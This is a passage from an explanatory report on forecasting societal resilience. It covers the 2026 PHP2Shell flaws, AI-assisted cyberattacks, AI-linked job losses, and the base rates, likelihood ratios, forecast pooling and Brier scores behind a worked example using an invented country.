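The July fall was therefore a manageable disruption, while AI debt could still cause a systemic one. The debt would look more dangerous if government bonds became very hard to trade during a fall in AI shares, or if defaults on data-centre loans made lenders refuse credit to unrelated companies. It would look less dangerous if AI companies paid for more of their investment from earnings or by issuing shares, because shareholders can lose money without anyone defaulting.

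### The PHP flaws of October

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). In August, security researchers working with an AI model found two critical flaws in it, later nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker crash a website, read its memory or, in some cases, take control of its server, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fix, but details leaked two days early and they rushed it out on 21 October. Attempted attacks began within hours.

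The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. For most people, these shutdowns were the main effect of the flaws. About three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

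In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Irei reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites while many feared that attackers using AI would act before fixes were in place.

The flaws turned out to be harder to exploit on live websites than in a demonstration, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated. But some sites may have escaped because their owners closed or fixed them in time, so the small number of break-ins doesn't show whether the fear was justified.

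It is better to judge a closure by what the organisation knew at the time. Suppose a break-in would harm an organisation as much as 100 days offline. Closing for two days is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. A police force with sensitive records could reasonably have expected a reduction that large in October, but a restaurant whose website shows only a menu probably couldn't.

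PHP fails the test of shared dependence on two counts, since a great many websites rely on software that only a few people maintain. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Counting the websites that use PHP would have revealed how widely it is used, but not how few people maintain it.

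The result for substitutes is mixed. Nobody could replace PHP within a week, but most organisations can do without a website for a few days. Some had little control over how long they had to wait, because sites on shared servers depended on the hosting company and older versions of PHP got no official fix.

The attacks also began before many owners could respond, so the case fails the speed test. It does better on the spread test, since there is no sign that one compromised website usually led to another. It also does better on the feedback test for October itself, though stolen passwords could lead to further break-ins later.

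The shock did affect some of the people who were supposed to help. Australia's cyber security agency took down its website, which carried its guidance on the flaws. The confirmed break-ins were mainly through firewalls, which organisations buy to protect themselves. Even so, the developers produced a fix and most repair work could continue.

It is too early to be sure about lasting harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a fix keeps out the next attacker but does nothing about passwords already stolen, which may go unused for weeks. Three quiet weeks are therefore only partly reassuring. Repairs can also fail. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* reports that in November another flaw got around the October fix, so everyone who had updated had to update again. At that point nobody had reported attacks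 using the new flaw.

Like the CrowdStrike outage, this was a manageable disruption that revealed a dangerous dependence. Evidence of large thefts that nobody noticed in October would make it more serious. A similar flaw that was easy to exploit and took a month to fix could become systemic, because hospitals and tax offices can't keep their online services closed for that long.

### The autumn rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

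The PHP emergency came during a broader increase in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

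The most striking figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about 52 a day, at least eight times the spring rate. The rush to fix PHP can't explain the increase, because the count ended before the flaws became public. But a breach at one shared supplier can produce many reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has published a precise share.

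On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). A forecaster of resilience most needs to know how many services failed and how long they took to recover, and a warning about targets doesn't show either.

An increase in attacks is different from an increase in how far each one spreads. If N separate attacks succeed and each failure causes R more on average, the expected total number of failures is N/(1 − R).

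| Successful attacks (N) | Further failures caused by each (R) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| 800 | 0.9 | 8,000 |

The Japanese figures resemble a move from the first row to the second. This is a serious increase in harm, but in the long run each attack still causes only one further failure on average. A move to the third row would be much more dangerous. It could happen without any change in the attackers' methods if overworked technicians took longer to isolate infected systems.

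For this reason, the condition of the repair teams matters more here than in the other cases, but there is little public evidence about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an intruder read more than 3.2 million records at Zeabur, a company that hosts other firms' software, using credentials that Zeabur had failed to replace after an incident in August. Incomplete clean-ups like this would become more common if a country's technicians were overwhelmed, but one case doesn't show that they are. The best data would be the number of unresolved incidents each month and the average time to restore service.

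The results of the test for shared dependence are worrying. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that companies and public authorities rely heavily on a few outside suppliers while cyber threats are growing. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank of England drew a similar lesson from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Whatever caused them, these outages are examples of what losing a supplier would do.

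Few organisations publish the results of drills, so it is unclear how well they could manage without those suppliers. The attacks were faster than before, which puts slow defenders at greater risk. But the NCSC judged that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all of them, which suggests that defenders can keep R well below 1. One theft can supply the passwords for the next, so a feedback loop is possible, though no published figures show successive rounds getting larger.

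Most organisations can rebuild their systems, but they can't make personal data secret again once it has been taken. According to Infosecurity Magazine, someone took data on 8.8 million people from Denmark's national population register. People can't change their date of birth the way they can change a password. This kind of harm can accumulate even when every affected organisation is working again within a week.

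The rise in attacks looks manageable so far, but this judgment is less certain than the one about the July share fall because there are more figures on attacks than on recovery. A backlog of unresolved incidents that grew for several months would be a reason to revise it, as would long, simultaneous failures of essential services that normally back one another up, such as hospitals and water companies. If recovery times fell while the number of attacks stayed high, that would suggest defenders were adapting.

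### Job losses

Call centres are among the first places to look for job losses from AI, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a decline of just under 2% a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but this doesn't prove that AI caused all of it. In the Philippines, call centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association.

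Layoffs that companies blame on AI are still few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count may overstate AI's effect on jobs if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it if they stop replacing people who leave. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, but a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one.

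Overall unemployment in the United States was only 4.0% in November, but hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). In Britain, employers' hiring plans were broadly flat in early summer. The Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) attributes this to weak demand and labour costs as well as automation. Overall unemployment can stay low even when young people struggle to find their first job, because older workers are keeping their jobs.

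These losses pass most of the tests. They are slow enough for governments to respond, and there is no sign yet that laid-off workers are cutting spending enough to cause further layoffs on a large scale. Tax offices and benefit systems still work. Shared dependence varies by place, because a town with one large call centre has much more to lose than a national economy. Many workers find substitutes for their old jobs, but often worse ones. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some of the lost jobs may never return, which matters less if the workers find good jobs elsewhere.

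The tests are poor at detecting slow erosion, however, so it is worth asking what job losses would do to the Political Stress Indicator. They could affect all three of its components:

| Term | How AI could move it |
|---|---|
| Relative wage | Falls if displaced workers accept lower pay, or if output grows faster than pay |
| Elite numbers and income | Owners' incomes rise first, then more people join the elite and compete |
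| Public debt relative to GDP | Rises if taxes on work shrink, falls if AI makes the economy grow fast enough |
| Distrust of government | Rises if people blame politicians for lost jobs |

Current job losses would barely affect the index through wages. If they lowered typical pay by 1% relative to GDP per head, then with the values from the earlier example, the index would hardly change at first. After ten years, the elite share would have grown from 1.00% to 1.02% of the population, raising the index by about 4%.

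Growth that doesn't raise workers' pay would matter far more. If AI raised GDP per head by 20% while typical pay stayed the same, the relative wage would fall from 1 to 0.83. After ten years at that level, the elite share would reach 1.4%, and the index would be about double its starting value even if debt and distrust hadn't changed. This could happen without any job losses, so a forecaster who tracks only layoffs and unemployment could miss the larger source of pressure.

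The formula could also miss the people who are most dangerous according to the theory. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry, which employ many graduates. If these careers shrink, a larger number of ambitious people will compete for fewer good positions. But the index uses wages to estimate the number of elites, and its only measure of available positions is the number of government employees. Forecasters should add a direct measure, such as the share of recent graduates in jobs that require a degree.

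So far the evidence fits a contained adjustment better than a slow pressure, but two or three years of data are too few to rule out a slow pressure. That explanation would fit better if output per head grew for several years while typical pay did not, or if graduate hiring fell and stayed down. There would be less reason to worry if displaced workers regained their old pay within a couple of years.

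### The four cases compared

| Test | AI shares and debt | PHP flaws | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dependence | Fails: AI firms are about a quarter of world share value | Fails: many websites, few maintainers | Fails: few major suppliers | Mixed: severe only in some places |
| Lack of substitutes | Passed in July | Mixed: brief closures were bearable | Unclear: few published drills | Mixed: new jobs often pay less |
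| Spread faster than response | Passed in July; a larger shock might not | Mixed: fast attacks, little spread | Mixed: faster attacks, but mostly preventable | Passes |
| Self-reinforcing feedback | Passed in July: forced selling faded | Passes so far | Unclear: stolen passwords may be reused | Passes so far |
| Damage to repairers | Passes, but governments have less room to borrow | Mostly passes | Unclear: little data on backlogs | Passes so far |
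| Irreversibility | Passed in July; bad debts could last longer | Mostly passes; some thefts may be undiscovered | Mixed: systems recover, private data doesn't | Unclear: some jobs may not return |
| Verdict | July fall manageable; debt a growing systemic risk | Manageable | Manageable so far, with low confidence | Contained so far; possible slow pressure |

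## Combining the evidence and scoring the forecast

A probability attached to a precise question is easier to score than a verdict such as "manageable so far". The example of an invented country, Lorania, shows how a forecaster might estimate such a probability.

The question is whether, at any time from 2027 to 2036, Lorania's government will fail to collect taxes or pay its staff for at least three months in regions that hold a quarter of the population. Suppose 5% of comparable countries had such a crisis in a typical decade. The figures for Lorania are made up, and a real forecaster would be less sure of theirs.

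### Updating on two indicators

A likelihood ratio measures how much an indicator should change an estimate. It is the share of crisis countries that had the indicator beforehand, divided by the share of stable countries that had it. If high pressure (falling relative wages, a crowded elite and rising debt) came before 60% of crises and was present in 40% of stable countries, its likelihood ratio is 1.5. If slow recovery from small disturbances came before 50% of crises and was present in 25% of stable countries, its ratio is 2.

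Lorania has both indicators. To combine them, the forecaster turns the 5% into odds, 0.05/0.95 or 0.053, and multiplies:

new odds = 0.053 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.158

probability = 0.158 / 1.158 = 13.6%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such countries, 50 have a crisis, and 15 of those (30%) had both indicators. Another 95 (10%) of the 950 stable countries also had both. A crisis therefore followed in 15 of the 110 countries with both indicators.

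Even with two warning signs, Lorania will probably get through the decade. The ratios would have to multiply to 19 to bring its risk to 50%. For comparison, being in the Task Force model's top fifth had a ratio of about 4.5 in 1995–2004. Researchers have no such figure for the Political Stress Indicator or for slowing down in whole countries, so a forecaster has to guess those ratios and should keep the guesses fairly close to 1.

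### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the indicators are separate pieces of evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example of how this can fail. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two people each see a flip come up heads, so each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The combined estimate should be 4/5 if they saw different flips of the coin but 2/3 if they saw the same flip, and we can't tell which happened from their estimates alone.

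Lorania's indicators could both come from a shrinking tax base, which raises debt and leaves less money for repairs after a flood. In that case, many high-pressure countries will recover slowly even if they never have a crisis. The forecaster therefore needs to know how informative slow recovery is among high-pressure countries. If 60% of the high-pressure countries heading for a crisis recover slowly, and so do 50% of those that stay stable, the ratio is only 1.2. The odds become 0.053 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.095, and the probability is 8.7% instead of 13.6%.

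### When pressure is high but recovery is fast

The absence of an indicator is evidence too. Half of the crisis countries recovered quickly, compared with three-quarters of the stable ones, so fast recovery has a ratio of 0.67. This table gives Lorania's risk for each combination, using the same invented shares:

| Indicators | Risk if they are separate evidence | Risk if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
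| High pressure, slow recovery | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| High pressure, fast recovery | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Low pressure, slow recovery | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Low pressure, fast recovery | 2.3% | 2.4% |

When pressure is high and recovery is fast, the two nearly cancel out and the forecast is close to the base rate. The 12.8% arises because slow recovery is rare among stable countries with low pressure, so finding it there suggests a problem that the pressure index has missed.

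Before doing this arithmetic, the forecaster should find out why the methods disagree. Choosing the one that gives the expected answer would defeat the purpose of having two. If the recovery data are government-controlled bread prices, for example, the forecaster should ignore them and use the pressure ratio alone, which gives 7.3%. The methods may also disagree because they describe different periods. Pressure can take decades to cause trouble, while recovery speed describes the country now, so it would be reasonable to put more of the risk late in the decade.

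### Adding an AI shock

The 5% base rate comes from decades in which AI could hardly have caused a crisis. The forecaster can add the risk as a separate branch. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack stops most electronic payments in Lorania for two weeks at some point in the decade, and a 10% chance that such an attack would cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. The branch adds a risk of 20% × 10% = 2%. Combined with the 8.7% from other causes, the total is

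1 − (1 − 0.087)(1 − 0.02) = 10.5%

The six tests for systemic risk can help set the 10% estimate, for example by showing whether shops could switch to cash. The estimate should also be specific to Lorania, because a government that is slow to repair flood damage may also be slow to restore payments. AI's gradual effects on wages and debt belong in the pressure indicator, so including them here too would count them twice.

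### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems.

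Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%.

These misses are correlated because AI's abilities tend to improve together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts therefore count them as one large error, which good forecasters will sometimes make. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. The clear miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the benchmark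 most relevant to an attack on payments. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd's results are a reason to expect Lorania to face capable attackers sooner. Suppose the 20% chance of an attack came from a 40% chance that AI makes one feasible within the decade and a 50% chance that somebody then carries it out. Increasing the 40% to 70% raises the chance of an attack to 35% and the total risk of a crisis to about 12%.

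The results don't justify raising the chance that an attack would cause a crisis, because forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how much it harms a society. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Pooling several forecasters

Suppose five forecasters put Lorania's risk at 4%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%. The mean is 13%, the median is 10%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 11%. The median is a sensible default when one estimate is far from the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

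An average of forecasts can be too moderate if the forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends plain averaging when their evidence overlaps heavily. When it doesn't, the paper recommends "extremizing", which means moving the average towards 0% or 100%.

Extremizing a forecast of a rare event should move it away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. Suppose three forecasters start from 5% and each finds different evidence that doubles the odds, so each arrives at 9.5%. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds by eight, which gives 30%. A standard formula that pushes estimates away from 50%, for example by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, would instead lower their average to 3.3%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing and can even call for the opposite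 adjustment. Lorania's five forecasters have read the same statistics, so their median of 10% is reasonable without adjustment.

Forecasters can now cheaply add AI systems to the pool. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the July comparison used an old human baseline and left out discussion among forecasters. It cites trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Even if AI systems match superforecasters, ten runs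 of one model share most of their evidence, so they should count for little more than one forecaster.

### Forecasting ten and 25 years ahead

Most forecasting tournaments resolve within months, so their results reveal little about ten-year forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would have a border change or lose territory to a secession. A good forecaster gives high probabilities to the changes that happen and low ones to those that don't.

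| Forecasts | Average over 10 years: changes that happened / did not | Average over 25 years: changes that happened / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 62% / 4% | 72% / 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 44% / 6% | 52% / 13% |
| Borders, experts | 37% / 6% | 37% / 14% |
| Borders, others | 46% / 7% | 41% / 14% |

Both groups could tell likely changes from unlikely ones even 25 years ahead, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell faster with time for border changes, which are closer to the crises that interest a forecaster of resilience. Pooling helped most at 25 years. Many people also didn't raise their estimates enough as the period got longer. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by using the hazard formula.

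This evidence is encouraging but limited. Tetlock and colleagues had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Technology seems harder to forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. The AI branch is therefore probably the least reliable part of the Lorania estimate.

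### The Elon University survey

In a survey by Elon University, 45% of experts said people would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient once AI plays a much larger role in their lives. That figure is the share of experts who expect low resilience, not the probability that societies will fail to cope. If 45% of engineers call a bridge weak, each of them may still think it has only a 1% chance of falling this year.

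The sample is also a problem. Anderson and Rainie (2026) call the survey a "non-scientific canvassing" in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. They invited more than 4,000 experts, not chosen at random, and 386 answered. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers also can't be checked against a later outcome, and Rainie says in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* that the team wrote the questions with individuals in mind. The experts' essays are more useful because a forecaster can turn their concerns into testable questions. For example, a worry about dependence on AI could become a question about whether hospitals can get through a day-long drill without it.

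Professional forecasters can also confuse opinions with probabilities. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the institute first reported a figure of 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The experts had been estimating what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected its wording.

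### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast for Lorania scores 0.01 if there is no crisis and 0.81 if there is one. Lower is better. Averages over many forecasts are more informative, as in this example with 100 countries, five of which have a crisis:

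| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every country | 0.250 |
| 0% for every country | 0.050 |
| 5% for every country | 0.048 |
| 30% for ten countries, three of which have a crisis, and 2% for the rest | 0.041 |
| 80% for the same ten countries, and 2% for the rest | 0.066 |

The last two forecasters picked the same ten countries, but the one who said 80% did worse than someone who never predicts a crisis. That forecaster was badly calibrated. Good calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, since giving every country 5% is perfectly calibrated here without distinguishing between countries. In the study of nuclear weapons, experts and others were about equally well calibrated, but the experts did better because they were better at telling countries apart.

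The Brier score penalizes forecasters too lightly for dismissing a catastrophe that then happens. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% score 0.98 and 1.00, which is nearly the same penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens. The same two forecasts then score 4.6 and 9.2, so the more dismissive forecaster gets twice the penalty.

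### Why rare outcomes need many cases

The outcome in Lorania alone can't show whether the method works. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crisis by 2036 and another gives 2%. If no crisis comes, the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second fall by only 8%, because both thought a crisis was unlikely.

Forecasts for many countries are easier to check than a forecast for one. If forecasters give each of 200 countries a 10% risk of a crisis and they are right, about 20 crises should occur. If the true risk is 5%, there should be about ten. A cutoff of 15 crises would identify which of the two risks is right about nine times out of ten, if crises in different countries are independent.

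A similar check found that some experts had overestimated the number of biological attacks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds up experts' probabilities of such attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The higher estimates implied 5.4 attacks, but apparently there was only one. If those estimates were right and the attacks were independent, the chance of one or fewer would be 3%.

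Showing that an indicator improves on the base rate takes far more data. With the shared-cause figures for Lorania, using both indicators lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.0475 to 0.0465. Researchers would need about 2,200 ten-year forecasts, or more than a century of results from every country in the world, for an 80% chance of showing that the improvement wasn't luck.

The practical solution is to test the method on smaller, more frequent outcomes. Researchers could forecast whether each government will pay its staff late within two years, or how long tax revenue will take to recover from the next bad harvest. If 30% of 190 countries had one of these problems, the test would include 57 events by 2028. They would also have to show that late pay tends to precede a real crisis. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on long-term ones, and in the 2022 tournament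 short-term accuracy had no clear relation to people's views of long-term risk.

### Forecasts that change their outcome

A published warning can lead people to prevent the crisis it forecasts. If Lorania's government responds to the 10% forecast by building up emergency funds and a backup payment system, the crisis may never come. Critics could then call the warning a false alarm, even though it may have been very useful.

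Forecasters can guard against this by publishing conditional forecasts. For Lorania, they might give a 13% chance of a crisis if the government has no backup payment system by the end of 2028, and 7% if it has one. They score only the forecast whose condition comes true. The gap between the two may not equal the effect of the backup system, because a government that builds one may be better run in other ways, or may have built it because it already expected trouble. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about elections, where voters may change the government because the economy is already bad.

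A warning can help to bring about the crisis it predicts, which makes the forecast look better than it was. Suppose Lorania owes 80% of GDP and refinances a quarter of that each year. If the label "fragile state" leads investors to demand 2 percentage points more interest, the government pays an extra 0.4% of GDP in the first year and 1.6% once it has refinanced everything. If taxes bring in 20% of GDP, the eventual increase takes up 8% of revenue, which the government can no longer spend on repairs.

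Governments can use a forecast that a society is losing resilience for their own ends. Lorania's president might cite it to justify postponing an election or arresting opponents, and a hostile neighbour to justify intervening. Officials who dislike the forecast might stop publishing the data behind it.

Forecasters can reduce these dangers, though no method of publishing avoids them all. A probability published with its reasons is harder to misuse than a label, and a fixed publication date makes it harder to time a warning for political effect. If a warning describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, forecasters can first tell the people who can fix it and leave a dated copy of the warning with an independent body, so that the details stay private for a while but the forecasters can't rewrite them later.

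### A record sheet

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts are hard to score because they are vague or because nobody still collects the data. Even Turchin's numerical forecast of 2017 left open which five years it covered. A short record can prevent most of these problems:

| Entry | Lorania |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the government fail for three months or more to collect taxes or pay its staff in regions with a quarter of the population, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036? |
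| Source | Finance ministry accounts, or three named specialists if the accounts stop or are unreliable |
| Base rate | 5% a decade, from a named list of comparable countries |
| Evidence | High pressure: ratio 1.5. Slow recovery, given high pressure: ratio 1.2 |
| AI branch | 35% chance of a payments attack × 10% chance that it causes a crisis |
| Individual forecasts | 4%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 30% |
| Published forecast | 10%, the median |
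| Conditional forecasts | 13% without a backup payment system by the end of 2028, 7% with one |
| Reasons to revise | Two more years of slower recovery, a failed payments drill, or a lasting rise in relative wages |
| Scoring | Brier and logarithmic scores across all countries, compared with 5% for each; late-pay forecasts scored in 2028 |
| Interests | Who paid for the forecast, and who saw it before publication |

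When the estimate changes, the forecaster should add a new dated entry and keep the old one. Otherwise someone who moves from 10% to 90% a week before the crisis could claim to have seen it coming.
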